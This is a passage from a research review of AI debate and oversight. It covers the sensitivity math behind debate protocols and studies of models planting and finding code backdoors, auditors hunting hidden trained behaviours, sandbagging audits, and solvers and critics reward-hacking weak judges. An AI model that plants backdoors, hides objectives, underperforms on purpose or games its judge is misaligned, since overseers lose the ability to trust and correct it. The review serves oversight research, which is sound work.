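The measure in step 2 is called fractional block sensitivity. A sensitive block is a set of sub-claims that would reverse the conclusion if the proposer's answers to exactly those sub-claims were wrong. Give each sub-claim i a weight tᵢ of zero or more, so that the weights in every sensitive block add up to at least 1. The fractional block sensitivity, ρ, is the smallest total weight that achieves this:

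ρ = min Σ tᵢ, where Σ tᵢ over the members of B is at least 1 for every sensitive block B.

It is also the smallest ρ for which a correct argument is ρ-stable.

The critic picks each sub-claim with probability tᵢ/ρ. If the proposer's conclusion is false, the sub-claims the proposer answered wrongly form a sensitive block, because correcting them all would reverse the conclusion. The weights tᵢ in that block sum to at least 1, and all the weights sum to ρ, so the critic picks a wrong answer with probability at least 1/ρ. The critic needs to know how the sub-claims combine, but not which answers are wrong.

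In the earlier example of a majority among 99 published papers, a proposer that defends a false claim by listing 66 supporting papers is wrong about at least 17 of them. The critic therefore gives each of the 66 a weight of 1/17, which makes ρ = 66/17, or about 3.9. For long lists with two thirds in favour, ρ is 4, and one random check catches a lie at least a quarter of the time. If the proposer lists only 50 papers, each needs a weight of 1, so ρ is 50 and the critic has to check them all to be certain. The same calculation gives these values:

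| Papers said to support the claim | Wrong answers needed to reverse the result | ρ | Minimum chance that one check catches a lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 of 99 | 1 | 50 | 2% |
| 51 of 99 | 2 | 25.5 | 4% |
| 60 of 99 | 11 | 5.5 | 18% |
| 66 of 99 | 17 | 3.9 | 26% |
| 80 of 99 | 31 | 2.6 | 39% |
| 99 of 99 | 50 | 2.0 | 51% |

These rules improve on prover-estimator debate because the guarantee holds for every individual question and honesty is a dominant strategy, meaning that it is each debater's best choice whatever the other does. The critic therefore doesn't have to be rebuilt when the proposer changes.

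### The cost of checking and a lower bound

The judge sees a lie only if it survives from each level to the next. If ρ is the same at all d levels, a single debate catches a false claim with probability at least 1/ρ^d, so the number of times the debaters have to repeat the debate grows as ρ^d. If each claim has 99 sub-claims, ρ = 4 and there are five levels, ρ^d is 4⁵ = 1,024, while the complete argument has 99⁵ basic claims, or about 9.5 billion.

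Catching a false claim with 95% probability would take about 3,070 debates, each ending in one human verdict. An honest proposer wins all of them if it answers every sub-claim correctly and the judge never errs. But if the judge wrongly rejected one true basic claim in 1,000, an honest proposer would lose about as often as the theorem guarantees that a dishonest one will. The judge's error rate must therefore be well below 1/ρ^d, which is harder to achieve for deeper arguments.

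Doubly-efficient debate would settle the same claim with one human verdict, but the debaters would have to go through all 9.5 billion basic claims. The proof for prover-estimator debate does not support handling 99 sub-claims at once, because the bound on the critic's size would include a factor of 2²⁹⁷, or about 10⁸⁹.

Li and colleagues also prove that no other rules can do much better with the same argument if they treat human judgement as a black box. They consider a checker that combines an honest critic with the judge, sees the entire argument and can talk to the proposer. If each of the argument's d levels has a sensitivity of at least ρ, a checker that is right with probability at least 1 − ε needs at least (1 − 2ε)ρ^d judgements. With ρ = 4, five levels and 95% reliability, it needs at least 922. This total includes both judgements made by a person and those predicted by the critic.

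If the checker makes m judgements, there is always a set of basic claims that would reverse the conclusion if they were false and that the checker looks at with probability at most m/ρ^d. Someone could make exactly those claims false, and the checker would usually not notice. The proof assumes that all the basic claims are different, since otherwise one judgement could settle many of them.

Debate rules could get below this limit only by using something about human judgement other than its answers. Some of the strongest results on proofs by a single AI system use the code of the checking procedure, but Li and colleagues consider it implausible that anyone could do the same with human judgement. They mention work by Chen, Kalai and Xi in which no opposing debater is needed if the conclusion still holds when a small fraction of the judgements are corrupted, or if the judgements follow a simple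 algebraic formula. They also leave open whether a critic could exploit the limits on the proposer's computing power.

### Claims that a program has no backdoor

The following argument about backdoors is derived from Li and colleagues' definition and is not a result in their paper. Suppose a proposer divides a program into n parts and argues that it is safe because every part is clean. A single bad part overturns this conclusion, so each part is a sensitive block on its own and needs a weight of 1, which gives ρ = n. If one of 1,000 parts is bad, checking one part at random finds it 0.1% of the time. The rules therefore save no work compared with checking every part.

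Regrouping the parts does not help. If the proposer repeatedly halves a set of 1,024 parts over ten levels, ρ is only 2 at each level, so the critic cannot object that the argument is too sensitive. But ρ^d is still 2¹⁰ = 1,024, the number of parts. According to the lower bound, to be right 95% of the time, other rules that treat human judgement as a black box would also need at least 90% as many judgements as there are parts.

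An AI critic can feasibly check all 1,000 parts and show the judge the bad one. The amount of checking becomes a problem when the harm comes from a combination of parts that look harmless separately. A program with 1,000 parts has 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three. For the claim that none of these combinations is harmful, ρ is the number of combinations. If the proposer argues instead that the program behaves properly on each of 2¹²⁸ inputs, ρ is 2¹²⁸.

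Even without the sensitivity problem, the judge would have to be able to decide the last sub-claim, and the honest proposer would have to know the answer. A debate about the program that compares a pseudorandom generator's output with a stored 256-bit value would end with the claim that the generator never outputs that value, and no judge can tell whether that is true by looking at the value.

### Evidence of safety that is less sensitive

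The sensitivity of a safety argument depends on how many things must go wrong before its conclusion is false. Here are some examples in which the proposer says that every sub-claim is true:

| Conclusion | What would overturn it | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 parts are clean | One bad part | 1,000 |
| Fewer than 10 of 1,000 parts are faulty | Ten faulty parts | 100 |
| Most of nine versions of the program are clean | Five bad versions | 1.8 |
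| At least one of five safeguards will prevent harm | The failure of all five | 1 |

The claim that fewer than ten parts are faulty is less sensitive because it is weaker. It is useful for ordinary bugs, whose harm grows with their number, but it is also true of a program with one backdoor.

In the claim about nine versions, separate programmers would each write a version of the same program, and the system would act on the majority's output. If each version independently had a 0.1% chance of containing a backdoor with the same trigger, the chance that at least five did would be about one in eight trillion. But if one dishonest proposer wrote all nine, or supplied a component that they all used, voting would add no protection. The sub-claim that a particular version has no backdoor is still a claim about every part of it.

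Overlapping safeguards help more. Suppose a program could do harm only if it contained a backdoor, got around a block on outside connections and escaped a monitor. The conclusion that no harm will result is then false only if every safeguard has failed, so ρ is 1, and the critic may put all the weight on whichever safeguard is easiest to check. If the block consists of 20 simple rules, the debaters can examine those rules instead of the program's 1,000 parts. This works only if the block would prevent the harm by itself, which it would not if people later copied the program elsewhere.

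Some sensitive arguments need no human judgement. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical sub-claims in a computer-checkable language such as Lean and use debate for the rest. A proof whose million steps must all be correct is extremely sensitive, but a computer can check every step with little compute. For some programs, a proposer could prove that the code meets a precise specification, and the debate would then be about whether the specification excludes everything harmful.

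Collecting many independent opinions does not by itself show that a program has no backdoor. Suppose 99 reviewers examine a program and report finding nothing, and the proposer argues that it is clean. As a majority vote, this argument has a ρ of only 2. But if the program contains a backdoor that no reviewer could have found, all 99 reports are true and the conclusion is false. Li and colleagues' rules require that true sub-claims always lead to a true conclusion, so the judge should not accept this step unless the proposer can also show that the reviewers would have found a backdoor.

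## How well language models find planted flaws

A failed search is good evidence that a program is sound only if the critic's detection rate is high, and someone has to measure that rate. A critic that must produce a witness can't win by reporting a flaw in a sound program. In most experiments with language models, however, the model only gives a verdict, such as whether a program contains a backdoor. A model that calls every program suspicious has a detection rate of 100%, so the detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate, the share of sound programs in which the model reports a flaw.

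*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) summarises work that OpenAI published in 2022 and 2024 on critiques written by language models. The critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and in code written by models, but the critics also reported problems that did not exist. The 2022 work found that larger models were better critics but also wrote answers that were harder to criticise. Greater ability therefore helps both sides of a debate, and only an experiment between equally capable debaters can show which side it helps more.

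### Equal models planting and searching for backdoors

In the Backdoor Code game of *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, the same 14 models planted backdoors and searched for them, so some games were between equals. The researchers used 225 Python programs that solve competition problems. The planter thought of five possible backdoors, put the most promising into a program and named the input that would trigger it. It had up to five attempts to produce a working backdoor. A backdoor worked if the program gave the wrong output on the trigger but still passed its original tests, which the planter could not see. The searcher then read the program without its comments and said whether it contained a backdoor. It did this five times, and the majority verdict counted.

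The searchers had the advantage. Even the strongest planters did not win significantly more than half of their games against the weakest searchers. Stronger models produced more working backdoors, but their working backdoors were no more likely to escape notice than those of weaker models.

However, the searcher's share of wins can overstate its detection rate, because the searcher also wins when the planter fails to produce a working backdoor. If a planter succeeds in 60% of its games and half of its working backdoors go undetected, the searcher wins 70% of the games with a detection rate of 50%. The searcher also judged only programs with a working backdoor and did not have to name the trigger, so a searcher that always answered "yes" would have won every game.

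The backdoors were fairly simple too. Each had to fit into one short program and fool only automated tests, and many were obvious to people. Some were harder to spot, such as one by ChatGPT-4o that only three searchers recognised. All the models date from early 2025 or before.

The study also estimates that if the planter's general rating is 400 points above the first overseer's, a chain of progressively stronger overseers would succeed 10.0% of the time in Backdoor Code, compared with 51.7% in a debate game. But the ratings of the 14 models differed by at most 274 points, so these figures extrapolate beyond the data.

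Some developers train a single model to plant bugs and repair them, which also makes the two sides equal. In *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* (2026), a bug counts only if it makes at least one test fail, and the repairer sees the test output. The repairer therefore knows that a bug exists and has a clue to its location, whereas a backdoor makes no test fail. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025), the planter also weakens the tests to hide its bug. Both projects aim to make models better at programming, and neither measures how often a model finds a hidden bug without help. According to *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair*, a planter rewarded only through test results can drift towards unrealistic bugs, so its training method ties the planter to a reference set of bugs. Planted-flaw tests may have the same problem.

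### Mistakes that pass the visible tests

*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) measured how often an auditor missed flaws that nobody had planted and how often it flagged correct code. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote two solutions to each of 540 programming problems. Dong kept the 110 solutions that passed the tests Haiku could see but failed a hidden set, along with 150 correct ones. The auditor, GPT-5.6 Terra, saw the specification, the visible tests and the code. It flagged 10.7% of the faulty programs in one reading. In eight readings, it flagged 30.0% of the faulty programs and 16.0% of the correct ones.

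The earlier formula for a failed search needs a correction when there are false alarms. If d is the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, an alarm multiplies the odds of a flaw by d/f, and the absence of an alarm multiplies them by (1 − d)/(1 − f). For a program with a 10% chance of a flaw, eight readings by this auditor would increase the chance to 17% if they produced an alarm and reduce it to 8.5% if they did not.

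Dong also tested the auditor on scientific code and on data sets with deliberately inserted faults. The last two columns of this table follow from the two rates:

| Material | Flagged when faulty | Flagged when correct | Effect of an alarm on the odds | Effect of silence on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General code | 30.0% | 16.0% | × 1.9 | × 0.83 |
| Scientific code, with the whole problem as the task | 87.7% | 68.7% | × 1.3 | × 0.39 |
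| The same code, with one step as the task | 72.8% | 36.0% | × 2.0 | × 0.43 |
| Data sets with inserted faults | 46% | 2.9% | × 16 | × 0.55 |

The auditor flagged 65 of the 140 faulty data sets, and 61 of those flags concerned the inserted fault. An automatic check written from the data's documentation flagged 92. Together they flagged 112, so each method caught some that the other missed. In another test, Dong gave the auditor 25 false results that were consistent across the report, the results file and the log. The auditor flagged 23 of them, and a program that compared the numbers flagged none.

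For code, Dong counts any objection serious enough to block the program as a detection, even if it does not concern the real mistake, so the auditor may have located the mistakes less often than the reported rate suggests. Some of the false alarms may be justified. In the data and results studies, Dong read every flag on a supposedly clean item and found that the auditor had noticed real defects in how the items were made.

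Adding one sentence to the auditor's instructions, telling it to look for what the visible tests did not cover, raised the number of faulty programs it flagged in one reading from 10 to 25 out of 56. The share of correct programs it flagged also rose by about 12.5 percentage points, although that increase could be due to chance. A judge who tested the auditor without that sentence would have underestimated what it could do.

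The results also depended on the threshold for objecting. In eight readings, a stronger model from the same company as the programmer blocked only 3.6% of the faulty programs and 3.3% of the correct ones. But it raised some objection to 59.1% of the faulty programs and 34.0% of the correct ones. It blocked so few partly because it considered most of its objections minor.

With more searching, the models flagged more of the faulty programs but also more of the correct ones. Twenty readings by models from three families flagged 48.2% of the 110 faulty programs and 36.0% of the correct ones at least once. The models never flagged the other 57 faulty programs. For 44 of those, two model raters judged that the specification did not settle which output the hidden tests expected, so a critic may have had no way to tell that the program was flawed.

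*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) finds that models frequently judge correct programs to be faulty and that more elaborate instructions can make this worse. *RTLReviewBench* (2026), which tests model reviewers on hardware designs, reports that they rarely miss bugs but routinely reject correct designs. Asking for the reasoning before the verdict helped more than any other change. The paper also reports that testing with artificial bugs hid some of the reviewers' misses, and it recommends using real defects where possible. A critic's success on planted flaws may therefore overstate how well it finds real ones.

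### Searching real software

Language models can find real vulnerabilities in widely used software, according to *Refute-or-Promote* (2026). But the maintainers of curl, a common program for transferring data, permanently closed their scheme for rewarding bug reports after AI-generated submissions pushed the share of confirmed reports below 5%. At that rate, a judge must examine more than 20 reports for each real flaw. In March 2026, HackerOne paused a similar scheme, the Internet Bug Bounty, because it could not keep up with the volume of reports.

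In one of the paper's own searches, more than 80 AI agents, including some assigned to refute such claims, unanimously endorsed a nonexistent vulnerability in the encryption library OpenSSL. A single practical test revealed the error, so agreement among many critics could not replace a witness that someone could run.

Like other records of past searches, these reports do not yield a detection rate. Most of the flaws were also accidental, so the reports provide little evidence about how well models find a backdoor that someone has tried to hide.

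### Hidden behaviours in trained models

Researchers have run planted-flaw tests on whole language models by training a model to behave badly in a particular way and asking an auditor to find out how. *Topology-Conditioned Backdoors* (Wang and Mannby, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic as evidence that auditors can recover hidden objectives in such tests.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, made 56 versions of the model Llama 3.3 70B. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or being secretly loyal to a country, and further training made it less likely to admit this. Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, audited each version, writing up to 25,000 tokens (words or parts of words) while investigating, and then made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. At least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs with an ordinary chat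 interface, and in 58.0% with the best additional tool, which used a separate model to write varied openings for the audited model to continue.

Access to the target's internals did not reliably help the auditor. On models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions and received the milder training against confession, five tools for examining or changing internal activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models that had learned from example conversations, the tools made almost no difference. One tool, meant to steer the target towards honesty, reduced overall success to 22.3%. Sheshadri and colleagues observe that an auditor may not use a tool enough, or may fail to turn the evidence into the right hypothesis. A critic given access to a proposer's activations could have the same problems.

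The auditor in *AuditBench* knew that each target had a hidden behaviour, so these success rates include no false alarms. Wang and Mannby did include a clean model. They trained a model with seven billion parameters to write secure code when it appeared to be working alone and vulnerable code when its output appeared to be going to other AI agents. On new tasks, it inserted a vulnerability in 96–100% of the second kind of case and in none of the first. A more capable model then read 36 unlabelled samples of its output, and repeated the audit ten times with different samples:

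| Auditor's conclusion | Model with the backdoor | Clean model |
|---|---|---|
| The model has a hidden policy | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| The trigger is work with other agents | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The first conclusion is almost worthless as evidence, but the second distinguishes the two models well. This supports asking a critic to name the trigger instead of only expressing suspicion. However, the auditor had an easier task than a critic usually does, because it was stronger than the target and the samples included outputs produced with the trigger present.

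In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), showing that a backdoor exists was easier than locating its trigger. The researchers applied a statistical test, calibrated on clean models, to the changes that training had made to a model's weights. The test flagged every backdoor they tried, but they call naming the trigger "the hard problem". At first it also flagged two of six clean models, which had trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. After they corrected for the size of the changes, it flagged none of the six and still detected all 50 suspect models with backdoors. These were small models, and for one type the threshold depended on a single clean example. The backdoors were also not the cryptographic kind that theory shows can be undetectable.

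An audit may also have to check whether a critic is faking inability. In the trial round of *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a team of people had 40 person-hours to examine five models, two of which deliberately underperformed. The team found clear evidence against one, whose answers to programming problems contained obviously deliberate errors. The other gave wrong answers to very easy questions, but not consistently across repeated tests, so the team called the evidence inconclusive. The team put the probability of deliberate underperformance at 15%, 15% and 30% for the three honest models. That is a good result for about eight person-hours per model, but the honest models had no odd behaviours that might have misled the team.

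### Debates in front of weak judges

Early debate experiments with language models mostly gave the debaters a text that the judge could not see. A debater could win by quoting the right passage, so the experiments tested whether debate supplies missing information. In 2024, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind extended the tests to mathematics, coding and logic, where the judge could see the whole problem but was weaker than the debaters. Debate helped the judge more than consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* notes that debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

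Elasky and colleagues studied debates that were closer to one between a proposer and a critic. One model solved a programming problem or a visual puzzle, and a copy of that model said whether it agreed with the solution. A weaker judge saw the problem, the solution and the arguments. Compared with consultancy, debate raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points for three of five model pairs and had no effect for the other two. The score gives equal weight to the judge's performance on correct and incorrect solutions.

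Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's objections. An objection could be, for instance, an input on which the program failed. In the three critic-judge pairs where debate helped, the judge accepted wrong solutions 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points less often and rejected right ones about as often as before. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less once a critic had spoken. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. Elasky and colleagues treat these conditions as a hypothesis because they tested only five pairs.

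In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained one Gemini model both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise solutions, with a smaller model as the judge. Without a critic, the solver learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, and the judge's verdicts became steadily less reliable. The verdicts stayed reliable for much longer when there was a critic. The solver's best accuracy was 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without it, compared with 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers. A weaker judge was easier to fool, but letting the solver reply to the critic made up for this.

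In preliminary runs, the critic learned to sway the judge by writing ever longer critiques. It soon won on almost every problem, so it must have been defeating many correct solutions. Limits of up to 150 words per critique prevented this but left the critic less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think models probably learn to exploit the judge by default. Another approach is to check the critic as well. Li and colleagues mention work by Shao and colleagues (2025) on mathematical reasoning, in which one model criticises a proof and another criticises the critique.

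People may be better judges of debates than weak models are. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports five experiments with 507 human participants in total. In one, debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 about little-known technologies raised the share of participants' judgements that were correct from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser did not raise it. Among model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, and Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the fall could be due to chance.

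None of these experiments was designed to include a flaw that the debaters could not locate. In the debates about technologies, the researchers chose one true and one false statement for each question, and a capable debater could argue for the true one from what it knew. In the mathematics and coding experiments, the critic surely missed some wrong solutions. But the judge decided only whether the final answer was right, so a critic could object by solving the problem again and getting a different result, without finding the wrong step. A critic has no such alternative when it must find a secret trigger in a program or the flaw in an obfuscated argument whose conclusion it can't refute briefly.

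### Whether planted bugs survive testing

Some AI safety researchers think that subtle planted bugs rarely survive careful testing. They point out that software companies cope reasonably well with careless or malicious employees by having staff check each other's work, and can dismiss anyone they catch. They also cite the Underhanded C Contest, whose entrants write innocent-looking C programs that secretly misbehave. These researchers think decent engineers would catch almost all the entries with tests, compiler warnings and an editor that highlights the code's structure. Their claim is strongest when the planter needs a particular outcome, because a bug with a specific effect is harder to disguise than one that merely causes a fault. The Backdoor Code game gives this view some support, since the planters often failed to produce a working backdoor.

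Others doubt that C bugs are so easy to catch. Programmers developed specialised tools such as Valgrind, which looks for memory errors, because ordinary tests and compiler checks miss many of them. One sceptic read the winning entries of the 2008 contest and could not work out what they did. Someone replied that simple tests would expose the misbehaviour. They can both be right, because a tester who tries the right input does not need to understand the code.

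Sceptics have a stronger example in Dual_EC_DRBG, a method for generating random numbers that the US National Security Agency (NSA) helped to design. Outsiders took more than five years to establish that it had been weakened. Testing programs against the published design could not have exposed the weakness, because it was in the design itself. The NSA had also altered part of an earlier encryption standard, DES, and outsiders understood why only after they discovered the attack that the change was meant to resist. The change made DES safer, but it shows that skilled reviewers can study a component for years without knowing its purpose.

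The companies' record leaves out any planted bugs that they never found. In Dong's faulty programs, ordinary mistakes passed a set of visible tests, and several models missed them on repeated readings. The visible tests were limited, though, and the hidden tests did catch the mistakes. The two sides could test their disagreement by giving skilled engineers a mix of innocent and underhanded C programs, with a fixed number of hours for each, and asking for the input that triggers the misbehaviour.
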